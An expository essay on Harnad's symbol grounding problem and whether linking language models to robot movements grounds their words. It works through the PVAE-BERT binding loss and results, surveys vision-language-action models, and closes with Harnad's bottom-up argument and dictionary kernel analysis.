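# Does connecting a language model to a robot's actions ground its words? Harnad's symbol grounding problem

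## Harnad's symbol grounding problem

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols inside a machine could mean something to the machine itself, and not only to the people who built it or read its output. The psychologist Stevan Harnad, who gave the problem its name, argued in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) that a machine that only shuffles symbols gives them no meaning of their own, and that some of the symbols need a connection to the world through the senses.

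Engineers now build systems that seem to have such a connection. They take a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, and train it further to turn an instruction such as "pick up the cup" into movements of a robot arm. The word "cup" then has some link to a cup on a table. Whether it is the kind of link Harnad wanted depends on what he thought was missing and what he thought would supply it.

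### Symbol systems and the Chinese room

For several decades before 1990, the prevailing theory in cognitive science held that the mind is a symbol system. In Harnad's strict sense, a symbol system is a set of arbitrary tokens and rules for manipulating them based only on their shape, not their meaning. The tokens can be scratches on paper, holes in a tape or events in a digital computer, and the rules are also written in tokens. Simple tokens combine into strings, which can be recombined, and an outsider can assign meanings to the whole system so that its strings describe objects and states of affairs.

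A program for long addition is a small example of a symbol system. It replaces the shapes "7" and "5" with a "2" and carries a "1", and it would do the same if the shapes stood for nothing. A thermostat is not a symbol system, because although we can describe it as obeying the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", that rule appears nowhere inside it.

If thinking is symbol manipulation in this sense, the hardware shouldn't matter. A brain, a computer and a person with a pencil would all have the same thoughts if they ran the same program. The philosopher John Searle attacked this implication in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980). He discussed programs from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although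 the story doesn't include that detail. Enthusiasts believed that the program literally understood the story.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him which shapes to hand back when he receives others. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call what he returns answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of the story. He has done everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, so Searle concludes that running the program can't give a computer understanding either.

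Searle drew a sweeping conclusion about machine understanding, and he thought that putting the program inside a robot would not change it. Harnad took a narrower problem from the example. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad wants to know how a system's symbols can be meaningful, whatever understanding turns out to be, and that unlike Searle he expects the problem to have a solution.

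Harnad is looking for meaning that is *intrinsic* to the system. The word "flour" in a cookbook means something only because readers know what flour is, and Harnad calls this sort of meaning "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads. A cook's thought about flour, by contrast, is about flour whether or not anyone interprets it. The slips of paper that leave Searle's room have only parasitic meaning, like the words in the cookbook.

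### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad's own thought experiment has two versions. In the first, you try to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. You look up a word and find a string of characters, then look those up and find more characters, on what Harnad calls a merry-go-round. This is difficult but possible. Codebreakers and scholars of dead languages have done something close to it, using word frequencies and good guesses about what an ancient culture would write about. They succeeded because they already had a language and knew a great deal about the world, which let them match the new symbols to meanings they already knew.

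If the same dictionary had to teach you your *first* language, you would have no earlier words to match the characters to, and the dictionary would be your only source of information. Harnad thinks this task is impossible, and a purely symbolic machine faces the same one. In a footnote, he says it would be just as impossible if the learner also had the entire body of Chinese literature, all its computer programs and anything else that symbols can encode. That material is close to what a language model trains on, though Harnad wrote the footnote decades before anyone built one on that scale.

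A learner would need surprisingly few words from outside the dictionary to learn the rest from definitions. *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) describes work in which Harnad and his colleagues treated a dictionary as a graph. Each content word (a noun, verb or adjective) is a point, and an arrow runs from every word in a definition to the word it helps to define. Because definitions are circular, the arrows form loops. The researchers looked for the smallest set of words whose removal breaks every loop, which mathematicians call a minimum feedback vertex set. Anyone who already knows those words can learn all the others from definitions alone. The set contains about 1,000 words, and many different sets of that size would work, all drawn from a core of roughly a tenth of the dictionary. The learner would still have to learn those first thousand or so words by some means other than definitions.

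Defenders of the symbolic theory replied that symbols get their meanings when the symbol system is connected to the world "in the right way", for instance through cameras. Harnad objects that this leaves nearly all of the problem unsolved. For the symbol "horse" to pick out horses, the system has to distinguish a horse from a mule or a donkey, from any side and at any distance. Plugging in a camera doesn't give it that ability, and a system that could do this for everything it has words for would already have solved most of the problem of cognition.

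### Horses, stripes and zebras

Harnad's proposal starts from two human abilities. People can *discriminate* between inputs, which means judging whether they are the same or different, and how different. They can also *identify* an input, which means giving it a name that marks it as a member of a category. We can tell two horses apart without knowing what a horse is, so Harnad supposes that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms.

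Harnad proposes that discrimination relies on *iconic representations*, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. The system compares two objects by laying one icon over the other and registering the mismatch.

Icons are useless for identification because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. For example, there is no visible border between the icons of horses and the icons of mules. The system therefore has to filter its icons, keeping only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever it might confuse with them. The result is a *categorical representation*. A few of these may be innate, but evolution could hardly have provided every category a person would need, so people must learn most of them from experience.

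The next step adds a name, an arbitrary token that the system produces whenever it detects a member of the category. Harnad doesn't think this is enough for "horse" to mean horse. The system has a reliable response to horses, but a stock of such responses is only "an inert taxonomy". Words in a language also combine into statements, and the names can't yet do that.

Meaning arrives with *composition*, when the system strings names together into descriptions of what belongs to which category. Harnad's example is:

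"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who can recognise horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra could use this string to identify one at first sight. The new word gets its grounding from the old ones. Harnad thinks the rest of a language can be built from a grounded starting set in the same way, given a few logical words such as "not" and "all". He claims only that some set of words must have direct support from the senses, and "horse" need not be one of them.

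Harnad illustrates the merry-go-round with the Chinese dictionary entry for "zebra", which reads "striped horse". A learner who has only the dictionary goes round in circles, because looking up those words leads only to further entries. The same definition teaches a new word to a person who knows horses, because that person already connects "horse" and "stripes" to something other than definitions.

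In his later work, Harnad calls the two routes *direct sensorimotor grounding* and *indirect verbal grounding*. In direct grounding, a learner perceives and acts, and so learns to pick out the members of a category that a word then names. In indirect grounding, the learner learns a new word from a description made of words that are already grounded. A description can teach only a learner who has already grounded its words, so the learner must first ground some words directly.

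### What neural networks were for, and what the paper leaves out

Harnad points out that his scheme leaves open how the system finds the features that separate horses from mules. He gives this job to neural networks, an approach that researchers in 1990 usually called connectionism. A network receives icons with feedback about their correct names, and it adjusts the strengths of its internal connections until it stops confusing the categories. In this way, the network forms the connection between the name and the thing.

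Harnad thought a network could ground names but not combine them into sentences. By his definition, a network isn't a symbol system, because its patterns of connections can't be separated and recombined according to a syntax. A pure symbol system can do this, but its symbols aren't grounded. He therefore proposed a hybrid, in which networks connect the elementary names to the world and symbol manipulation builds everything else from them.

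The 1990 paper contains surprisingly little about movement. Harnad sets motor skills aside in a footnote, assuming that his account of the senses will also apply to them, though he grants that motor grounding will matter just as much. His later account gives action a larger part. In it, a learner finds out which features matter by trial and error, trying to do the right thing with an object (such as eating or naming it) and experiencing the consequences.

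### T2 and T3

Harnad also needed a way to tell when a system had succeeded, so he extended Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine's written conversation can be distinguished from a person's. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad (2001) calls this purely verbal test T2, or the pen-pal test. He interprets it more strictly than most people do, requiring that the machine be able to keep up the correspondence for a lifetime, not just fool some judges for an evening.

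T3 is the robotic version. It asks for everything in T2 and also for lifelong human-level performance in dealing with the things that words refer to. To show why the verbal test isn't enough, Harnad suggests enclosing a blue object with one of the letters and asking the pen-pal to comment on it. A computer that can only receive and send symbols has no way even to begin. (Models that accept images could now say something about a photograph of the object. Picking it up is another matter.)

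Harnad classes everything short of these tests as a "toy", meaning a model of some fragment of what people can do. There are always more ways to produce a fragment of an ability than to produce the whole, so success on a fragment is weak evidence that the machine works as a mind does. By this standard, a robot that can clear a table and fold towels is still a toy, however well it does both. Harnad concedes that even a system that passed T3, with full human capacities, might lack subjective meaning, but he says such a system is as close as we can hope to get.

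### Asking the question of a language model

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that predicts the next word from the words before it. After "so long and thanks for", it should give "all" a high probability and "of" a low one. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Pretraining on a very large body of text automatically adjusts these numbers and the rest of the network so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next.

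This makes embeddings quite unlike classical symbols. In older language software, every word was a separate item, and "hotel" had no more in common with "motel" than with "conference", as Krishna (2026) explains in a university lecture. Words that appear in similar contexts have embeddings that lie close together. For example, "difficult" and "hard" both appear near mentions of steep hills and decisions, and a model can learn from that alone that they are similar.

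Harnad's definition of a symbol system doesn't fit language models, because a symbol's shape is arbitrary, while the values in an embedding reflect how people use the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this difference but argue that Harnad's question still arises. Patterns among words shape a text-only model's embeddings, so the model seems to have exchanged a merry-go-round of symbols for "a carousel of numbers". Harnad exempted neural networks from his problem in 1990, but he was thinking of networks that received sensory patterns along with names, whereas a network trained on text receives only the names.

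Harnad compares GPT-4 to a dictionary, whose words get their meaning from the people who wrote it. He thinks such a model has neither direct nor indirect grounding, because its descriptions don't rest on any words that were grounded directly. He also holds that grounding works from the bottom up, which is a reason to doubt that simply adding a robot body to a finished model would ground its words. Many researchers disagree with him. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided on whether a model understands what it reads and writes.

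### Two meanings of "only correlation"

People who doubt that a robot's words mean anything often say that the system has learned only a correlation. They may be making either of two complaints, and the difference between them matters.

They may mean that the link is unreliable. Suppose that in every training scene the cup stood to the left of the plate. A robot could then learn to respond to "pick up the cup" by reaching left, and nobody would notice until someone moved the cup. Harnad describes comparable failures in the symbolic programs of his day. A program would answer many questions about a scene, then fail to grasp that a phone doesn't disappear when someone hangs up and leaves the room. He thought that such errors, which are unlike the ordinary gaps in a person's knowledge, cast doubt on whether the program knew anything at all. Researchers can test a robot for this defect by changing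 the scene or the instruction and watching what the arm does.

Or they may mean that even a reliable link carries no meaning for the system. The photoelectric cell of an automatic door responds dependably to people who approach, and we sometimes say that the door knows when to open. Searle thinks this is a figure of speech, in which we lend the door our own purposes. Harnad similarly holds that the image in a camera doesn't mean the horse in front of the lens. Having the robot move cups around won't settle this objection, which already grants that the robot would reach for the right one. Settling it requires a philosophical account of what makes an internal state be about something. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) treats this "aboutness" as a wider problem than the physical reference on which Harnad concentrated, and finds that none of the proposed solutions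 really deals with it. In a blog post on the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise say that any theory of meaning for neural networks must distinguish genuine content from mere correlation, and they stress that having such content would not by itself amount to understanding.

Answering one complaint doesn't answer the other. The door shows that a dependable link may carry no meaning. For the reverse case, Harnad borrows an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People might learn the word "gold" from a shiny yellow metal and later discover that the features they had relied on fit fool's gold just as well. Harnad still holds that "gold" was the right word for what they had been trying to pick out all along, and that the faulty features were close enough to ground it. A robot that grabs the wrong object in a rearranged kitchen may be like those people or like the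 program with the disappearing phone, and we can't tell which from the mistake alone.

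## How a language model is bound to a robot's movements

Both complaints are about a link that engineers create by training. The robot models of 2026 have billions of adjustable connections, so the process is easier to see in a smaller, older system. *Language Model-Based Paired Variational Autoencoders for Robotic Language Learning* (Özdemir, Kerzel and colleagues, 2022) describes PVAE-BERT, a University of Hamburg system that connects BERT, a language model pretrained only on text, to the arm of a simulated robot. The system works with a vocabulary small enough to fit on an index card, and a one-line formula links its words to its movements.

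### Two cubes on a table

The robot is NICO (Neuro-Inspired COmpanion), a humanoid about a metre tall. The experiments used only a simulated version, built in the 3D graphics program Blender, which sat at a table with two cubes of different colours. It moved one cube at a time with its left arm, using five joints, while cameras in its eyes captured the scene. Each recorded movement is a series of time steps, each with five joint angles and a small camera image.

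NICO could push, pull or slide the left or the right cube, slowly or fast, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 actions. Each description consisted of a verb, a colour and an adverb, as in "push green slowly". With six colours, there were 36 descriptions. The researchers also gave every word a synonym, so each description had eight versions. Some of the synonyms were rather exotic, such as "azure" for blue, "unhurriedly" for slowly and "harlequin" for green.

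A description such as "push green slowly" gives the cube's colour but not its position, and the arm's path depends on where the cube is, whatever its colour. The network therefore needs the images to get from words to movements or from movements to words, just as a person who heard the description would have to look at the table to know where to reach.

The researchers manually set the start and end points of NICO's movements, and an inverse-kinematics solver computed the joint angles needed to put the robot's hand in each place. The researchers recorded six variants of each movement by shifting the start and end points slightly at random. PVAE-BERT learned from these recordings of an arm that another program was steering, so it had none of the trial and error that Harnad describes in his later account of grounding. Özdemir and colleagues nonetheless liken their approach to the way infants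 learn language while handling objects.

### Two autoencoders with no connection between them

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. The first half, the encoder, compresses the input into an embedding, and the second half, the decoder, rebuilds the input from that embedding. The embedding therefore has to contain any information the decoder needs and can't get elsewhere.

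PVAE-BERT consists of two autoencoders. The language autoencoder takes in a description and reproduces it. The action autoencoder takes in the joint angles and images of a movement and reproduces the joint angles. At each time step, its decoder computes the next five joint angles from the current image, the angles it has just produced, and what it has carried over from the embedding.

The researchers trained the two autoencoders, which have no connection between them, so that a description and the matching movement would get nearly the same embedding. Either encoder can therefore be used with either decoder. To turn an instruction into a movement, you put "push green slowly" into the language encoder and pass the embedding to the action decoder. To describe a movement, you put it into the action encoder and pass the embedding to the language decoder.

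In 2018, Tatsuro Yamada and colleagues had already linked two autoencoders with the same kind of loss. Their network learned one description for each movement, and it did badly when a movement had eight correct descriptions. The Hamburg group's next model, PVAE, used *variational* autoencoders instead. In these, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread, and the decoder receives a point drawn at random from near the mean. The decoder thus learns to work from a range of nearby points, and different points can lead to different wordings.

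Yamada's team had used one network to compress the camera images, but the Hamburg group also changed this step, training three networks, one each for the red, green and blue channels, and taking ten numbers from each. The table gives the share of test movements that each version described correctly. For the toy shapes, the researchers replaced the cubes with yellow objects such as a duck, a cup and a house, and named the object instead of its colour.

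| Version | 3 cube colours | 6 cube colours | 6 toy shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada's paired autoencoders | 33.6% | 33.3% | 65.3% |
| Variational autoencoders, one image network | 65.3% | 61.6% | 73.2% |
| Variational autoencoders, three image networks | 90.3% | 100% | 92.1% |

With six cube colours, better vision alone raised the score from 62% to 100%. Many of the earlier mistakes were descriptions such as "slide green fast" when the cube was red. A robot can evidently produce the wrong word because it sees poorly, even if training has connected its words to the right things.

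### Why BERT needed further training

In PVAE, the language encoder was a small network that the researchers trained from scratch on the three-word descriptions. It received each word only as a position in a 22-word list, which did not include "the" or "please". To let people phrase commands more freely, Özdemir and colleagues replaced this encoder with BERT, which had been pretrained on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They left the language decoder and the action autoencoder unchanged.

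The researchers expected a problem with BERT's embeddings. In ordinary text, "push the blue object" and "push the red object" can appear in much the same contexts, so a model trained only on text may give them similar embeddings, as it does "difficult" and "hard". But NICO has to move a different cube for each command. The researchers therefore fine-tuned BERT together with the rest of the system so that it would learn to distinguish such commands.

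BERT presumably already represented "red" and "blue" somewhat differently, since people don't use the two words identically. The worry was that the difference would be too small for the action decoder to use. Özdemir and colleagues report no run with BERT unchanged, so we can't tell how much the fine-tuning helped.

### The binding loss

A loss is a number that measures how badly a network is doing, and training adjusts the network's connections to reduce that number. PVAE-BERT's total loss includes the errors in rebuilding the descriptions and the joint angles. It also includes a standard term for each variational autoencoder, which regulates the means and spreads of its embeddings. Each of these terms concerns either words or movements. The binding loss connects the two, and the researchers gave it double weight.

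Training proceeds in batches of 100 pairs, each a movement with its description. Let $l_i$ be the embedding of the description in pair $i$, let $a_i$ be the embedding of its movement (in both cases the mean, without the random part), and let $d$ be the straight-line distance between two points. The binding loss is then:

$$L_{\text{binding}} = \sum_i d(l_i, a_i) + \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \max\{0,\ \Delta + d(l_i, a_i) - d(l_j, a_i)\}$$

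The part before the plus sign, which we can call the matching term, adds up the distances between each movement and its own description. It would be useless on its own, because giving every description and movement the same embedding would make it zero.

The separating term, after the plus sign, prevents that. For each movement, it compares the distance to the right description with the distance to every other description in the batch. A wrong description adds nothing to the loss if it is further away than the right one by at least a margin, Δ. Otherwise, it adds the shortfall.

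This example uses invented values, with two pairs in two dimensions and a margin of 1. The real embeddings are longer lists of numbers.

| | Description | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| "push red slowly" | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.4) |
| "pull red slowly" | (1, 0) | (1, 0.2) |

- **Matching term.** The pushing movement is 0.5 from its own description, and the pulling movement is 0.2 from its own. Together they add 0.70.
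- **Separating term, pushing movement.** Its distance to the wrong description, "pull red slowly", is √(0.7² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.81. It adds 1 + 0.5 − 0.81 = 0.69.
- **Separating term, pulling movement.** Its distance to "push red slowly" is √(1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.02. It adds 1 + 0.2 − 1.02 = 0.18.

The total is about 1.57. Most of it comes from the pushing movement, which is too far from its own description and too close to the description of pulling. If training moved the pushing movement to (0, 0) and the pulling movement to (1, 0), each would coincide with its own description and be one unit from the other description, and the loss would be zero. Actual training also moves the descriptions, because it adjusts both encoders.

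If we take the formula exactly as printed, its separating term treats some pairs as mismatches even though they mean the same thing. This happens in every batch, because a batch has 100 pairs but at most 36 different meanings. The term therefore tends to drive "push azure slowly" away from a movement described as "push blue slowly". The matching term counteracts this, because both descriptions belong to the same kind of movement. Judging by the test scores, the conflict did little harm.

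### Swapping "push" and "pull"

Suppose someone swapped "push" and "pull" throughout the training data, so that every description of a pushing movement began with "pull" and vice versa. An encoder trained from scratch would do just as well, because each word is only a slot in a list, and the connections attached to that slot start out with no relation to pushing or pulling.

We can construct the new solution from the network trained on the original data by swapping the connection strengths attached to the two slots, both in the encoder and where the decoder outputs words. The resulting network has the same embeddings and movements, and exactly the same loss.

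The swap shows that in an encoder trained from scratch, the link between a word and a movement comes entirely from the pairs in the training data. It doesn't show that "push" can't mean anything to such a system, because human names are arbitrary too. A child who grew up among people who said "pull" for pushing would learn to say it as well, and would mean pushing by it. Harnad's own proposal also relies on arbitrary names.

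BERT is different because it was pretrained on text containing both words. Before any training with the robot, its embedding of "pull" already reflects the contexts in which people write about pulling, which presumably resemble the contexts for "drag". If the researchers fine-tuned it on the swapped data, it might still learn the trained sentences. A command such as "drag the red cube" would be a better test. If "drag" never appeared in the robot training, the system could only interpret it through its similarity to familiar words, and after the swap, its similarity to "pull" would lead to the wrong movement.

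With the original data, the same route could lead to the *right* movement for a verb that nobody had paired with a movement. This would be the most interesting contribution a pretrained language model could make, because a link made for one word would extend to others through what the model had learned from text. It would also somewhat resemble Harnad's indirect grounding, although it would rest on similarity in use rather than on a description.

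### How well the translations worked

For the tests with BERT, the researchers placed red, green and blue cubes only with one another, and likewise yellow, cyan and violet cubes. This gives 12 arrangements, counting left and right separately, and 144 patterns when combined with the 12 actions. The researchers used 108 patterns for training and the other 36 for testing. Each pattern was recorded six times, so the test set had 216 items.

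The test patterns were new in a fairly weak sense. "Push red slowly" fits four patterns, since the red cube can be on the left or the right and the other cube can be green or blue. Every description likewise fits four patterns, and on average three of them were in the training set. Passing the test required more than memorising whole scenes, but it didn't require handling any unfamiliar words.

PVAE-BERT described 210 of 216 movements correctly (97.22%). The researchers counted a description as correct only if all three words were right, but accepted any of the eight synonymous versions. The version without BERT got all 216 right. All six of PVAE-BERT's errors were in the colour, for example "slide blue slowly" when the cube was red.

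We shouldn't expect BERT to improve this score, because the system doesn't use BERT when it describes a movement. The action encoder's embedding goes straight to the language decoder, so BERT can affect the result only by influencing training.

The researchers also had the system reproduce descriptions it was given, a task that does use BERT. PVAE-BERT got 80.56% right, against 100% for the version without BERT. Özdemir and colleagues think the two halves of the new language autoencoder are poorly matched, because BERT processes all the words of a sentence in parallel while the decoder produces them one by one.

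They then tried seven phrasings, still asking the system to produce the matching three-word description:

| Phrasing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "push blue slowly" | 80.56% |
| "slowly push blue" | 80.56% |
| "push the blue cube slowly" | 81.02% |
| "please push the blue cube slowly" | 81.94% |
| "push the blue cube slowly please" | 81.48% |
| "slowly push the blue cube please" | 81.48% |
| "could you please push the blue cube slowly?" | 79.63% |

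The phrasing made almost no difference, although the system had been trained only on three-word descriptions in a fixed order. This is an improvement on the older encoder, which could not process most of these sentences. Özdemir and colleagues go further, writing that the model becomes capable of "understanding unlimited variations of the same descriptions".

The test doesn't support that much, because the new phrasings changed the word order and added filler words but contained no verb, colour or adverb from outside the training vocabulary. A simple program that searched each sentence for the 22 known words and ignored the rest would handle all seven phrasings. The researchers never tried words such as "drag" or "crimson", so they didn't find out whether what BERT had learned about other words could affect the robot arm's movements.

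The evidence is thinner for turning an instruction into a movement, the direction that matters most for a robot. Özdemir and colleagues compared the joint angles that the system generated with the recorded ones. The mean squared error was very close to zero, and in the example they plot, three phrasings of one command gave almost identical movements. But they never ran the generated angles in the simulator, so no cube moved in response to an instruction, and they give no success rate for this direction. Given the low error, the arm would probably have gone to the correct side, but we don't know how often the hand would have touched the cube and moved it as instructed.

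### What the embeddings contained

The researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to examine the trained system's embeddings of the 36 descriptions and 144 movements together. The embeddings differed by speed along one direction, by colour along another and by verb along a third. The movements were arranged in the same way as the descriptions, so those matching "push red slowly" were grouped near that description.

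These directions ranked first, third and sixth by how much variation they accounted for. Özdemir and colleagues chose to display the third and sixth because those two separated colour and verb best, and note that the second to sixth accounted for similar amounts of variation. The plots therefore give a favourable view of the embeddings. Even so, a tidy separation of verb, colour and speed would be hard to find if the system had stored each description as an indivisible whole.

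The researchers found no direction in the embeddings that separated left from right. Movements that matched "push red slowly" formed one group, whether the arm went left or right. Two cases of pulling the left cube slowly could lie far apart because one cube was red and the other yellow. The embeddings thus grouped movements by their descriptions, even when the arm had done something different. The researchers conclude that the binding loss transferred an ordering from language to action.

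The formula helps explain this. To rebuild the joint angles, the action decoder has to identify the right cube. Either "left" or "red" would be enough, since the decoder also receives the images and can find the red cube in them. The descriptions contain only "red". If the embedding of a movement also encoded position, two movements with the same description but different positions would have different embeddings. At least one would then differ from the embedding of the description, which adds to the loss. Encoding colour doesn't add to the loss in this way, because the description also contains it.

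This explanation supports the researchers' conclusion, but they didn't test it directly by training an action autoencoder on the same movements without the binding loss. That comparison would show how the autoencoder arranges the movements when no words are involved.

PVAE-BERT dropped position because position made no difference to the description, which resembles the filtering behind Harnad's categorical representations. But the researchers had chosen which features would matter by writing descriptions that mention colour. If they had written "push left slowly" instead, the binding loss would have favoured position, and the model could have dropped the cube's colour.

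### From paired autoencoders to vision-language-action models

Larger systems now link language to movement with a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually start from a model pretrained on images and text from the web, then fine-tune it on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. Kadam and Parsa (2026) trace the term VLA to RT-2, a model from 2023, in their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models*.

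Training a typical VLA means comparing the movement the model produces with the recorded one and adjusting the model to reduce the difference. There is no binding loss, so the embedding of "pick up the cup" only has to help the model produce the right movement, given what the cameras show, and doesn't have to coincide with the embedding of any movement.

RT-2 did this with *action tokens*. A language model outputs tokens, so RT-2's designers divided each component of a movement into small steps and assigned a token to each step. In *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026) explain that OpenVLA, a later open model of the same type, outputs seven tokens at each time step: three for shifting the robot's hand, three for rotating it and one for the gripper. These tokens originally stood for pieces of English, and fine-tuning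 gives them their new use. Stulp and colleagues, repeating a comparison from earlier work, say this is "like controlling your arm by verbally saying which muscles should contract".

This method is also slow, and RT-2, which had 55 billion parameters (adjustable connections), produced only one to three movement commands a second. Dividing movements into fixed steps works poorly for fast, delicate tasks. One remedy was to compress a whole stretch of movement into a few tokens, and another was to stop using the language model's own output for movements.

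The company Physical Intelligence did this in 2024 with π0, which has an *action expert*, a separate network attached to the language model that produces continuous movements. Kadam and Parsa explain that the action expert can read the language model's internal states at every layer, so it can use the model's processing of the instruction and images without waiting for it to produce words. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them over several rounds into a short sequence of future movements. π0 needs about 73 milliseconds to produce a sequence and can control a robot at up to 50 steps a second. Its designers can choose whether errors in the movements adjust both the language model and the action expert or only the action expert.

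The amount of training data has also grown. PVAE-BERT was trained on 648 recordings of one simulated arm, while π0 was trained on about 10,000 hours of data from several kinds of real robot. Its successor, π0.5, also uses language during a task. Given "clean the bedroom", it first produces a smaller instruction in words, such as "pick up the pillow", and then the movements to carry it out.

Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind have two of the leading lines of VLAs in late 2026. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes it as the company's most capable VLA. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presents a model from April that can follow new commands and combine skills from different tasks. The model enabled one robot to fold laundry without any laundry data for that robot. In October the company began letting customers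 fine-tune its latest models on their own recordings. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes uses ranging from finishing machine parts to loading a dump truck with an autonomous wheel loader. Other current systems include NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, which draws on 20,000 hours of video filmed from a human point of view, and Qwen-VLA, which can both handle objects and navigate buildings.

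Google has also begun to control robots with general-purpose models that were not trained to output movements. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen plan a task, then write and run a program that moves the robot's arm.

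## The case that grounding must be built from the bottom up

A VLA learns from text and images before it learns to move things, and Harnad thinks this is the wrong order. He argues this most directly in *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, an exchange with GPT-4 that he published online. Grounding a model "top-down" would mean starting with its words and connecting them to the world afterwards. Harnad holds that a learner can only ground words from the bottom up, starting with things and what to do with them.

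### Mushrooms first, names later

In Harnad's account, learning a category means learning to do the right thing with its members. Someone who lives on wild mushrooms has to eat the edible ones and leave the poisonous ones alone, and may learn to do so by trial and error without having a word for either kind.

Learning the name comes next, a step Harnad calls trivial in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, a short commentary on another paper about language models. If you can already tell the two kinds apart, you only have to learn which word other people use.

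The description "striped horse" can teach a learner what a zebra is only if the learner has already grounded both words. Features such as stripes are categories too, so the learner has to acquire them first. This is why Harnad says in *Language Writ Large* that even indirect verbal grounding runs from the bottom up.

In Harnad's account, grounding requires more than associating words with things. He thinks a robot has no "things" to associate with words until it has learned to sort its sensory input.

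### A reference manual for a newborn

Suppose we put a language model into a robot that hasn't learned any categories. If the robot queried the model about how to recognise a poisonous mushroom, it would get an excellent answer in words it couldn't connect to anything. Harnad compares this to giving a reference manual to an infant who can't yet talk, and says the model would be "as useless as a bible to a baby".

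The model's vocabulary contains countless sets of words that are each enough to define the rest of the vocabulary. But the robot has to ground one of these sets on its own before it can use the definitions, and Harnad thinks this is most of the work. He concludes that designers may as well leave the language model out until the robot has done it. After that, the model could do for the robot what parents, teachers and books do for a child.

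GPT-4 suggested several ways a language model might speed up the early stage, such as directing the robot's attention to useful objects or pointing out features it had missed. Harnad replied that these were all examples of tutoring by a language model, not grounding in one. A tutor's words need to be grounded only for the learner. A printed dictionary can teach you the word "zebra", though nobody thinks the dictionary knows what a zebra is. So the fact that people learn a great deal from language models doesn't show that the models' own words are grounded.

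This distinction is easy to apply when a language model sends written instructions to a separate controller. It's harder to apply to a vision-language-action model (VLA) whose fine-tuning changes the language model's weights, because the tutor and the learner are then partly the same network.

Harnad wrote his commentary in reply to Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, who also think that language models lack grounding. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems as objects joined by arrows, to compare two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. On the human route, the person consults texts and interprets them. On the other route, the person writes a prompt, a model produces an output, and the person interprets that. The second route is sound for a situation $h$ when

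$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

Every claim a person takes from the model's output must be one that an ideally well-informed person could have drawn from reliable texts. Humans also have an "experience" arrow that runs straight to the world, which the model's route lacks. Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem by exploiting content that people have already grounded.

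Harnad agrees that the models are ungrounded, but he prefers the word "cheating" to "circumventing", since the models pass the verbal test with a superhuman set of crib notes. He also finds the experience arrow insufficient, because grounding requires the ability to act on things as well as receive input from them. This second disagreement matters more for robots. A VLA has cameras and an arm, so an arrow could easily be added to the diagram, but Harnad would still want to know whether the system had learned enough categories, by acting and being corrected, to define the rest of the language.

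### A dictionary with six words

Harnad proposes first grounding a set of about 1,000 words that breaks every loop of definitions in a dictionary. An invented dictionary with six entries shows how to find such a set.

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| land | what is not water |
| water | what is not land |
| big | not small |
| small | not big |
| lake | water with land all around it |
| pond | small lake |

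We count only content words and assume that the learner can already use words such as "not" and "with". The definitions contain two loops. "Land" leads to "water" and back, and "big" leads to "small" and back. Someone who knows none of the six words can't learn the words in either loop from the definitions alone.

Knowing one word from each loop is enough to learn the rest from their definitions. If you know "water" and "small", you can look up "land" and "big", then "lake", and finally "pond". If you knew only one word, you couldn't learn either word in the other loop this way. The smallest defining set therefore has two words, and there are four such sets, since you can choose either word from each loop.

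We can also shrink the dictionary by repeatedly deleting any word that doesn't help define another. We delete "pond" first and then "lake". The four words left are the dictionary's *kernel*, which contains every smallest defining set.

*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) applied this method to four English dictionaries. Harnad based his estimate on this work.

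| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest defining set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The first two are learners' dictionaries, whose publishers aimed to define everything with about 2,000 common words. Harnad's estimate of 1,000 is closer to the figures for the larger two. Those figures are the smallest that several days of computing found, and the true minimum may be a little lower, because finding the smallest set becomes extremely hard as a dictionary grows.

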